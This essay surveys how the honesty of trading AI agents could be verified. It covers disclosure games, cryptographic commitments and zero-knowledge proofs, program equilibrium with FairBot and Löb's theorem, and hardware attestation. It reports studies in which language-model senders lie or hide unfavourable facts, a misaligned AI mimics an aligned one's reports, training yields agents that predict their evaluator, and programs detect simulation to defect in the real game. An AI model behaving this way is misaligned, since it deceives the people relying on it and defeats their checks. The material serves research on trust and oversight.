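Unravelling also fails when the manufacturer doesn't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose half of all suppliers, whatever their quality, have no certificate. Those with certificates for 6 or 10 show them. Of the suppliers that show nothing, three quarters have no certificate and batches worth 6 on average, while one quarter are hiding a batch worth 2. The manufacturer therefore pays them 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. A supplier hiding bad parts gets 5 instead of 2, while those without certificates get 5 for batches worth 6 on average. An honest agent without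 a certificate can't distinguish itself by saying so, because a deceiver can say the same.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat missing evidence as a disclosure cost that is sometimes infinite, and let the cost vary between companies in ways outsiders can't see. When they fitted this model to companies' forecasts of their own earnings, it explained why many of them contained bad news, which the classical models rule out.

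A third problem arises when the buyer can't adjust its response finely. Suppose the manufacturer can only accept a batch at a fixed price of 5 or refuse it. The average batch is worth 6, so the manufacturer may as well accept silent suppliers, and then no supplier has a reason to prove anything. The manufacturer gains an average of 1 per batch. If it refused every silent supplier, those with batches worth 6 or 10 would show their certificates, and it would gain an average of 2 per batch offered. Shishkin and colleagues give an example in which a seller profits only from selling an expensive bundle. Quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer wants the bundle if she expects quality of at least 3/4. The seller proves only that quality is above 1/2. The expected quality is then exactly 3/4, so she buys, but in half of these purchases she would have refused if she had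 known the true quality.

Finally, the evidence may cover only part of what matters. *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom's 2008 survey, describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's low lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer has to consider which other charts the salesman did not show.

Language models also leave out unfavourable facts when they can't safely lie. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) had one model, the sender, describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another, the receiver, which had to guess the true attributes. Half of the 12 or 24 attributes were checkable, but the receiver could make only a few checks. The sender received a small penalty for each claim and a further penalty if a check exposed a lie. The study also tested two other sets of rules on one pair, with Grok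 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When claims carried no penalty and the receiver could check nothing, the sender lied far more. When the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver's guesses were most accurate under this last set of rules.

Some of the models were poor at drawing inferences from omissions. In the version with 24 attributes, senders left out between 50% and 77% of the attributes, weighted by their importance to the sender. Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, acting as receivers, guessed close to the average for whatever was missing. Some omissions were innocent, because each claim reduced the sender's payoff. But a receiver that never lowers its estimate when a fact is missing gives a deceiver no reason to disclose that fact. All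 these models date from 2025, and newer ones may discount omissions more.

### Proving a claim without opening the records

Confidentiality is a disclosure cost. The supplier in CCTI's example can't open its records without revealing confidential business information, so honest and fraudulent suppliers can give the same reason for withholding them. Two cryptographic tools can largely remove that reason.

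The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes it in two phases. The sender first sends a string that fixes a value, and later sends a key that reveals it. The scheme must be hiding, so that the receiver can't work out the value from the string, and binding, so that the sender can't reveal a different value. Neither property forces the sender to open the envelope. In the paper's example, a player who destroys the envelope loses the game, and a contract between firms would need a similar rule.

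Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, build a commitment from arithmetic with remainders. Both sides know a large prime q and two random numbers, g and h. To commit to a 0, the sender picks a secret exponent r and sends the remainder when g^r is divided by q. To commit to a 1, it sends the remainder of h^r instead. If q = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, the number 9 could be a commitment to 0, because 2^5 = 32 leaves remainder 9, or to 1, because 3^2 = 9, so the receiver can't tell which it is. With numbers this small, the sender could find both exponents and reveal the commitment as either 0 or 1, but nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer when the prime is large enough.

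The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the receiver that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the sender wants to prove that a commitment C holds a 1, without revealing the exponent x for which h^x equals C. The sender picks a random number k and sends h^k. The receiver replies with a random number c. The sender returns z = k + cx, and the receiver checks that h^z equals h^k × C^c. A sender that didn't know x could prepare a valid reply for only one value of c, so it would almost certainly fail. The receiver learns nothing about x, because the random k masks it. A variant proves that at least one of several commitments holds a 1, without showing which.

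Canetti and colleagues use these tools to replace a trusted go-between. The poet Goethe once gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a work and invited his publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. With a commitment, Goethe would not have needed the lawyer.

Suppose the secret price is 6, on a scale from 0 to 7. In binary this is 110, and the seller commits to each digit in a separate envelope. The buyer then offers 4, so the seller has to show that the price is at least 5, or 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 if its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1, so the seller proves those two facts about its envelopes. The buyer learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7 and that the seller fixed it before hearing the offer. If the buyer had offered 6 or 7, the seller would have opened all three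 envelopes and sold at 6.

The same method can prove the result of any calculation on committed numbers. A supplier's agent could commit to twelve monthly emissions readings and prove that the total is under a limit. An employer could commit to a hidden pay formula, prove that it rewards effort, and later prove that it paid what the formula required. According to Canetti and colleagues, the pricing examples need so little computation that they could run on smartwatches. A large quantum computer would break this version, and the method would then have to rely on a different hard problem.

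These proofs cover only the numbers in the envelopes. A supplier that tampers with its meter can still prove that the false readings add up to less than the limit, so the manufacturer also needs a reason to trust the meter. The two sides must also agree on an exact mathematical statement to prove, which Canetti and colleagues consider a main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs in practice. Such a statement is easy to write for a claim like "emissions were below 500 tonnes" but not for "this agent is honest." Developers are also working on proofs that a particular model produced a given output, which would identify the agent's software without showing that the agent is honest.

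If the statement is exact and the readings are sound, proofs that are easy to produce should make unravelling work again. An honest supplier can then prove its claim without revealing its secrets, so the manufacturer can again treat silence as bad news.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

No record can prove what an agent will do next month, but some promises are easy to check afterward. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises whose breach other players or an outsider can detect by watching what happens, without seeing how the agent makes its decisions. A promise to deliver by Friday can be checked this way, unlike a promise to negotiate in good faith. Courts or the loss of reputation can enforce checkable promises, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that almost any outside enforcement depends on this kind of checking.

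In the paper's main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can either announce a claim to the disputed part or send its navy. Each wants to be the only one to send a navy, which is worth 5 to that country, so they can't agree on a single outcome. Instead, they agree to write down their choices, reveal them at the same time, and use an agreed rule to turn the written choices into real actions.

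| Choices | Result without the agreement | Result with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −5.5, −5.5 |

If only the first country wrote "navy", for example, a public lottery gives it the whole seaway with probability 2/3 and otherwise gives the seaway to the second country. Winning the whole seaway is worth 8 and losing it costs 1, so the expected payoff is 5 for the first country and 2 for the second. Everybody can see whether the countries act as the lottery requires. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries write down what they would have done anyway, because the paper game has the same structure as the real one. Under that assumption, neither country is worse off in any row, and neither has to trust the other's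 motives.

Software agents could use cryptographic commitments instead of paper. As with a bond, the penalty for breaking the agreement must still exceed the gain. Some agents may also be able to read each other's programs and make a disclosure conditional on what they find.

### When the claim is about the agent itself

An agent's honesty is harder to prove than an emissions figure, because a deceiver can say whatever an honest agent would say. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines what a decision-maker can gain from an AI whose goals are either the same as the decision-maker's or exactly opposite.

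Suppose a hospital knows that 30% of its patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. It gains 1 by treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 by treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for not treating a patient. It chooses a patient attribute, such as a dietary habit, and asks the AI how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI knows the answer, but the hospital can check only how common the attribute is and that the overall need comes to 30%. A misaligned AI therefore reports both figures correctly and lies about which patients need treatment.

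Suppose 10% of patients have the attribute. In the best case, all of them need treatment and an aligned AI says so. In the worst case, none of them do, but a misaligned AI says they all do. The hospital receives the same report in both cases. Because the misaligned AI sends each message as often as an aligned AI would, the hospital can't tell from the report which type of AI it is dealing with.

The hospital can still benefit, because it decides how many patients the AI can affect. With an attribute that singles out 10% of patients, the AI can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 90%. The hospital treats a group only if at least half of it needs treatment. Half of that group would be 45% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30% need treatment. So it gains 0.1 per patient at best and loses 0.1 at worst. With an attribute that singles out 30%, it gains or loses 0.3. If the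 AI is aligned with probability 0.6, the expected gain from this second attribute is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. If that probability is below one half, the hospital should ignore the AI.

A misaligned AI has more room to lie when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and an attribute separates exactly those patients from the other 60%. The AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the hospital's records, and the hospital treats only the patients who don't need it. If the hospital fully trusts the AI, it gains 0.4 when the AI is aligned and loses 0.6 when it is misaligned, so its expected gain is zero if the AI is aligned with probability 0.6. At the same probability, the hospital does better with an attribute that singles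 out just under 20% of patients, because it then gains or loses about 0.2, for an expected gain of about 0.04.

These figures pair an aligned AI with the most helpful attribute possible and a misaligned one with the most harmful. The model also covers only one decision and two extreme types. A crooked supplier usually wants the manufacturer's money, not to harm it for the sake of it, so it may do less damage than the worst case. The manufacturer can still use the same precaution and let an unfamiliar agent decide only a small share of its orders, within totals it can check.

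Repeated tests might do better. Fudenberg and Liang cite work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which the decision-maker doesn't tell the AI which tasks are real. If the AI has imperfect recall and there are enough tests, misaligned AIs either reveal themselves or behave well to avoid detection, and the decision-maker gets the best possible result. But a new trading partner can rarely run that many tests.

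### What training can guarantee

A supplier might instead offer evidence that its agent's developers trained it to be honest. The impossibility result by Friedl and colleagues limits what such evidence could establish. It concerns eliciting latent knowledge, which means training a capable agent to report what it believes about things its questioners can't observe.

Researchers give the example of an agent that judges code. The agent could earn full marks either by reporting its beliefs or by predicting what the engineer who marks its answers would say. They call an agent that makes such predictions an evaluation simulator, and they prove that training may produce one even if every mark was correct.

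The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, such as trusting emissions meters that always read low in cold weather. In that case, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes may do less harm, because the agent can't learn to copy them.

The theorem about correct marks has three main assumptions: feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour, the training method does not favour one agent over another if they perform equally well, and the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its questioners describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent makes no errors about what it observes directly. Dropping these last two assumptions would probably make the problem harder, since it is unclear what an honest answer would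 be if a question is about something missing from the agent's picture of the world.

Each of the three main assumptions suggests a way to avoid the theorem's result. Developers could give feedback on the agent's internal workings as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues propose for future research. They could find a training method that favours honest agents over simulators. Real methods probably do favour some solutions over others, but we can't tell which from the theorem. Or they could keep to questions on which the evaluator is never wrong, such as whether a delivery arrived. Rewarding true answers then rewards honesty, because an agent does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely.

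The theorem still applies if a developer uses cryptography. The developer might prove, without revealing the agent's weights, that the agent answered every training question correctly. But an evaluation simulator would also answer them all correctly, so this proof would not show that the agent is honest.

A buyer that needs only honest conduct can avoid the problem by rewarding the truth in each dealing. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy is then to bid what the object is worth to it, whatever its disposition. But the auctioneer must hand over the object every time, whereas an agent with an honest disposition would answer truthfully even with nothing to gain.

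## What can be proved when agents read each other's programs

An auction produces truthful bids because an auctioneer runs it by fixed rules. Two firms that trade directly have no auctioneer, but their agents, unlike human traders, can read each other's programs before acting. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. Each firm now submits a program that takes the text of the other firm's program as input and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Proving that the supplier's program will cooperate then proves that the supplier will keep its promise to ship good parts.

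The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium for games like this in 2004. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, each able to read the others, in which no player gains by changing only its own program.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz had both firms submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that McAfee and Howard had each described such a program in the 1980s. When both firms submit it, the texts match and each firm gets 3. If the supplier submits anything else, the manufacturer's program defects and the supplier gets at most 1. Neither firm gains by switching, so both cooperate in a game they play only once, without a court or a deposit.

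The arrangement is fragile because the program only compares two strings of characters. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that two copies will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one programmer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other. Firms can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but agents written by strangers at different times will rarely match.

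Looser checks of the text are easy to fool, because a deceiver can copy words into its program as easily as it can copy the message "I am honest". As Oesterheld remembers it, many programs in an early tournament looked for particular words in their opponent's code, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### What the folk theorems allow

Exact copying can support many outcomes besides full cooperation. In game theory, a "folk theorem" describes every payoff an equilibrium can produce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's folk theorem for programs. Programs can sustain any payoffs that the players' strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their best to punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

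Suppose the manufacturer's program always cooperates and the supplier's cooperates only 60% of the time. The manufacturer's average payoff is then 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the supplier's is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. If each program defects whenever the other differs from the agreed text, this is an equilibrium, because the manufacturer would get at most 1 by changing its program. Many game theorists welcome folk theorems, but Oesterheld has mixed feelings because they permit so many outcomes that are bad for somebody.

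In 2010 Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a folk theorem for commitment devices in general, meaning anything that binds a player in advance to an action or a rule for acting. They had human institutions in mind as much as software, and their examples include legal contracts and price competition. Rules that depend on each other can be circular. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a vacation. If one person's rule is to do whatever the other does, and the other's rule is to do the opposite of the first, no outcome satisfies both rules. If each person's rule is to do whatever the other does, both going and both staying home satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which one happens.

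The devices of Kalai and co-authors avoid the circularity because each responds to the other player's device, which is fixed before anyone acts, rather than to their action. A device can then play its part in an agreed outcome if it faces the agreed device, and punish the other player if it doesn't. The theorem has the same weakness as Tennenholtz's program, since a device that isn't the agreed one is punished even if it would behave identically.

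### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. It could run the other program and copy its action, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot that instead looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a statement of arithmetic can express what a program will do or that another statement has a proof.

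If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. An opponent gets 3 if FairBot can prove that the opponent cooperates, and at most 1 otherwise. So if FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, the pair is a program equilibrium.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both would fail to find one and then defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% said that the search would fail and the program would defect.

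The proof depends on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The notation □P means "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove "□P implies P", then they also prove P. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. □A implies B, and □B implies A. This follows from the programs' design, since each cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
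2. □A and □B together imply A and B. This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) implies □A and □B. A proof that both statements are true also proves each of them.
4. □(A and B) implies A and B. This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The axioms can prove every line, so a proof of mutual cooperation exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

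The last step is the surprising one. Critch and colleagues explain it with a self-referential sentence, which a standard technique in logic makes possible. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate." Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof gives a second proof, which shows that Ψ has a proof. Combining the two gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and by line 4 they then do cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. This statement is Ψ itself, so we have proved Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.

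Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, because the argument depends only on what the programs do. They can also use somewhat different axioms and still cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. For the second test, it must also assume that the axioms are consistent, because contradictory axioms would prove every statement, including that a defector will cooperate, and FairBot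 would then cooperate with the defector.

Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting an unconditional cooperator is wise, because the cooperator may be a test. A player could choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that treat unconditional cooperators well. A program that reads the unconditional cooperator's text can't rule out that the conditional program is simulating it to check how it treats unconditional cooperators.

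### Proofs of limited length

No computer can run FairBot exactly as described, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Critch's version searches only for proofs of up to k characters. If k is 10, no useful proof is short enough, so the program defects even against a program that always cooperates. The question is whether two such programs cooperate when k is large.

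Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem which implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a function that grows fast enough with k. Suppose the axioms prove that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the axioms also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. To apply this to FairBots with equal limits, let p(k) be "two FairBots with limit k cooperate with each other", and let f(k) equal k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies.

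The result covers a family of programs that Critch calls G-fair. Roughly, a G-fair program cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. However, Critch and colleagues point out that FairBots reward only "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation they can verify, so a well-meaning supplier with tangled code gets the same treatment as a cheat. An honest agent's owner therefore has reason to write a program that is easy to prove things about.

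Searching for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Programmers can avoid this by putting a known proof first on the list, and two FairBots would then finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut helps less the more the programs differ. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether existing proof software could get two FairBots to cooperate with each other on an ordinary computer, and how much the two programs could differ.

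The harder problem is that today's agents are built around large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will output. A program that runs its opponent doesn't need such a proof.

### Simulating the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to stop two programs from simulating each other forever. Its program, which later papers call the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. If both firms submit the ε-grounded FairBot, each simulation usually starts another, but eventually one cooperates outright. Each simulation above it copies that action in turn, so both programs always cooperate.

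Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation. The table shows average payoffs against three simple opponents when ε is 0.05.

| Opponent | Opponent's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates half the time | 2.34 | 2.21 |
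| Always defects | 1.2 | 0.95 |

An unconditional defector gets 5 in the 5% of cases where the FairBot cooperates outright and 1 in the other 95%, so it averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. That is slightly more than the 1 it would get against the proof-based FairBot, but much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation is the best reply if ε is at most one third. If ε is higher, an opponent could average slightly more than 3 by defecting occasionally.

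A smaller ε lowers a defector's average payoff but requires more computation. At ε = 0.05, two of these programs run an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates outright. At ε = 0.01, a defector's average payoff is only 1.04, but the average number of simulations rises to 99. That takes little computation for a ten-line program, but a lot if each simulation means running a large language model through a negotiation.

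The method works only if the opponent can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. A program that could detect the difference, perhaps by checking a clock or trying to reach a bank, would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. In the theory, this can't happen because the program receives the same input both times.

With three players, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds to simulate. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some numbers removed from the front, so it simulates fewer rounds and the process has to stop. They prove that programs of this kind can reach any achievable payoffs in which every player gets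 more than its guaranteed minimum.

Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Suppose two players can deter a third, Alice, only by punishing her together. If Alice's program sometimes cheats at random, one player may see it cheat in simulation while the other sees it cooperate. The first then punishes her alone, which may not be enough to deter her.

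### Whether different programs cooperate with each other

Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that if one firm submits the proof-based FairBot and the other submits the ε-grounded version, both programs cooperate. The proof-based program is designed to cooperate if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program will. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or simulates its opponent and copies it, so it cooperates if the proof-based program does. Hence, if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates. The proof-based program finds that proof and cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded program.

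The note covers four designs: the two FairBots, PrudentBot, and a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". Any two of these cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium, provided the probability ε is not too large and PrudentBot is not too strict. PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, but at ε = 0.05 the ε-grounded FairBot does so only 95% of the time. If PrudentBot requires 99%, it defects, and the FairBot nearly always defects in return. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself does not achieve mutual cooperation with any of the four.

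This is encouraging for agents whose owners have never met, because they don't have to agree on a single program. But researchers designed all four programs to solve the same small game, in which it is clear what cooperation means.

In other games, agents that can read each other's programs may still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their users. The first user gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second user gets the reverse. Both get 1 from slot 3, and both get 0 if the assistants choose different slots. Each user may expect the other to submit a program that chooses that user's preferred slot but gives way to a program that always insists on the other slot. If so, both users submit programs that always insist, and the meeting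 doesn't take place.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest adding a second step, renegotiation. The programs first work out what their default versions would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, such as slot 3, they choose that instead. Under certain assumptions about what the players expect of each other, each will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Here that payoff is 1, so both users get at least 1 instead of 0.

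### Small changes that reverse the outcome

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues compare it with a seemingly friendlier program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This program never takes advantage of anyone, because it defects only against opponents that defect. Two copies of it defect against each other when their proof limits are large, although one would expect them to find no proof of defection and cooperate.

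The reason is again Löb's theorem. A short enough proof that both programs will defect would make both of them defect. Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists, just as it guarantees a proof of cooperation for two FairBots. The argument works the same way for either action, so each pair of programs does whatever its members are trying to prove. A program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" also ends in mutual defection with its copy, though its designer might well have thought the rule a sensible precaution.

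Allowing programs to search for longer proofs can make the outcome worse. With a very low limit on proof length, two of the friendly-looking programs find no proof and cooperate. With a high limit, they find the proof and defect. A developer could therefore see them cooperate in every test on a small computer and then defect on a larger one. Researchers also can't always predict what happens when two different designs meet. Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBot defects against the friendly-looking program, which cooperates, but they did not have a proof.

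They draw a practical lesson for companies and other institutions, whose rules are in some ways like programs. Before an institution opens its workings to a partner, it should change its policy from "cooperate unless we learn that they will cheat" to "cooperate once we know that they will cooperate". Two institutions with the second policy could inspect each other and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would need no enforcement, because believing it would meet each institution's condition for cooperating.

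### Disclosing a secret on conditions

So far, each firm has known everything relevant except the other's action. But an honest agent may also hold records that its partner could misuse. If a claim is too inexact for a zero-knowledge proof, the agent has to choose between keeping those records secret and showing them to its partner as evidence.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies this choice with an example of two countries close to war. The first country offers to divide a disputed territory, and if the second rejects the offer, they fight. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong or weak. It could let in inspectors, but they would also learn the location of a weak point that the first country could then attack.

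Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war reduces each country's payoff by 20. A strong army wins with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.2, and the first country thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the other's army is strong. A strong country expects 80 − 20 = 60 from war, so it rejects any offer below 60. A weak country expects 20 − 20 = 0, so it accepts any offer. The first country can offer 60 and keep 40 for certain. Or it can offer nothing, which gets it 100 from a weak country and 20 − 20 = 0 from a war with a strong one, for an average of 80. Since 80 is more than 40, it offers nothing, which leads to war if the other country is strong.

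A strong country doesn't gain by proving its strength. After an inspection, the first country would offer it 60, which is no more than it expects from war. If the first country also attacked the weak point and did damage worth 30, the strong country would be left with 30. So it keeps silent, which prevents the usual unravelling, in which those with good news reveal it.

If the two countries' programs can read each other, the second country's program could reveal its secrets only to a program that will offer a strong country 80 and leave the weak point alone. A strong country then gets 80 instead of 60, and the first country gets 20 instead of 0. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such conditional disclosure can support any achievable payoffs in which each player, given what it knows about itself, expects at least what it would get if the others punished it. These include payoffs with no waste.

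They also build a program that does this without requiring an exact copy. It extends the ε-grounded FairBot, and normally discloses only if the other program also discloses and plays its part in the agreed outcome. To prevent endless simulation, it sometimes discloses without checking, which a cheat can exploit. A cheat's expected gain is at most (1 ÷ (1 − ε)² − 1) times the highest payoff in the game, or about 11% of that payoff at ε = 0.05 and 2% at ε = 0.01.

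An agent that shows its program can reveal secrets stored in it. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private data in a separate module. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that lets out only their decisions and erases its contents if a copy tries to send out anything more. Di Giovanni and Clifton also assume in their model that whatever a program discloses is true. Conditional disclosure can give an honest agent a reason to open its records, but it doesn't show that the records are accurate.

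### How far the proofs reach

All these results assume that each firm runs the program it shows. Suppose the supplier publishes FairBot but runs an unconditional defector. The manufacturer's FairBot correctly proves that the published program cooperates, so it cooperates too and gets 0. The supplier therefore needs some other way to show which code it runs, such as a hardware attestation, and must be unable to replace the program between the inspection and the deal. Even then, the proof covers only the program's output, so it would still hold if the program ordered the warehouse to ship good parts and the warehouse shipped bad ones.

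Firms may also want to keep their programs secret, which is one reason Oesterheld expects that agents usually won't see each other's full source code. Partial knowledge may be enough for some purposes. Oesterheld describes related work in which each player learns only how similar the other's program is to its own, and in some cases this leaves only good equilibria. Someone dealing with a language model might know its instructions but be unable to learn much from its weights. Researchers have begun to test what models do when they can read each other's programs.

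Proof that an agent will cooperate in one game is also weak evidence that it is honest in general. A selfish owner submits FairBot because no other program would earn more against another FairBot. An honest owner may submit it too, so the program, like the bond, secures honest conduct without showing whether its owner is honest. Mutual trust could also help agents collude against outsiders, for example when sellers agree to keep prices high.

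Reading a very short program can reveal more than how it will treat the reader. A manufacturer that submits FairBot gets the same cooperation from FairBot and PrudentBot, but it can see from PrudentBot's second test that PrudentBot cheats anyone who trusts it blindly. Because there are only two possible actions, the program's text amounts to a complete description of its disposition. A large language model has no line like that test for a reader to find, and it can face far too many situations to list.

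Proving that a model has an honest disposition would require a precise definition of what it believes and a proof that it reports those beliefs in every situation it could meet. Rice's theorem rules out any procedure for settling such questions about behaviour for all programs. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, especially those written with proof in mind. A supplier could leave the negotiating to a language model but put the decision to ship in a small conventional program that the model can't override. The manufacturer might then be able to prove that the parts will ship once it has paid, but it would still have no proof that anything the model said in the negotiation was true.

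## Prototypes that prove which software an agent is running

Before a firm relies on a program that its partner has published, it needs to know that the partner's system is running that program and will keep running it.

In principle, two agents could settle this by building a new machine together. They would negotiate its program, watch each other during construction to make sure that program was installed, hand over what was at stake, and shut down. The new machine would then act for both. But two firms won't merge just to complete an order of components, and an agent on a rented server can't watch the machine being built. Engineers have therefore turned to chips that provide evidence of which code they are running, to repeating an agent's computation, and to cryptographic proofs.

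### How a chip vouches for code

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a computer that runs code its operator can't alter without being detected. Phones use these areas to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT managers in which 18% of organisations already used the technology in production and 57% were testing it.

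The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which code ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Suppose the supplier runs a public program on the manufacturer's question and some secret data of its own.

1. When the program loads, the hardware computes its hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one.
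2. The program runs and produces an answer. It then computes a hash of the question and answer together.
3. The hardware puts both hashes in a document and signs it with a key that the supplier can't reach.
4. The manufacturer's agent checks the signature against a certificate from the hardware's maker or the cloud company. It computes the hash of the public code itself and compares it with the first hash, then does the same for the question and answer.

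If everything matches, the manufacturer knows that this program gave this answer to this question. The supplier's data stays secret because the manufacturer needs only the public code to check the document.

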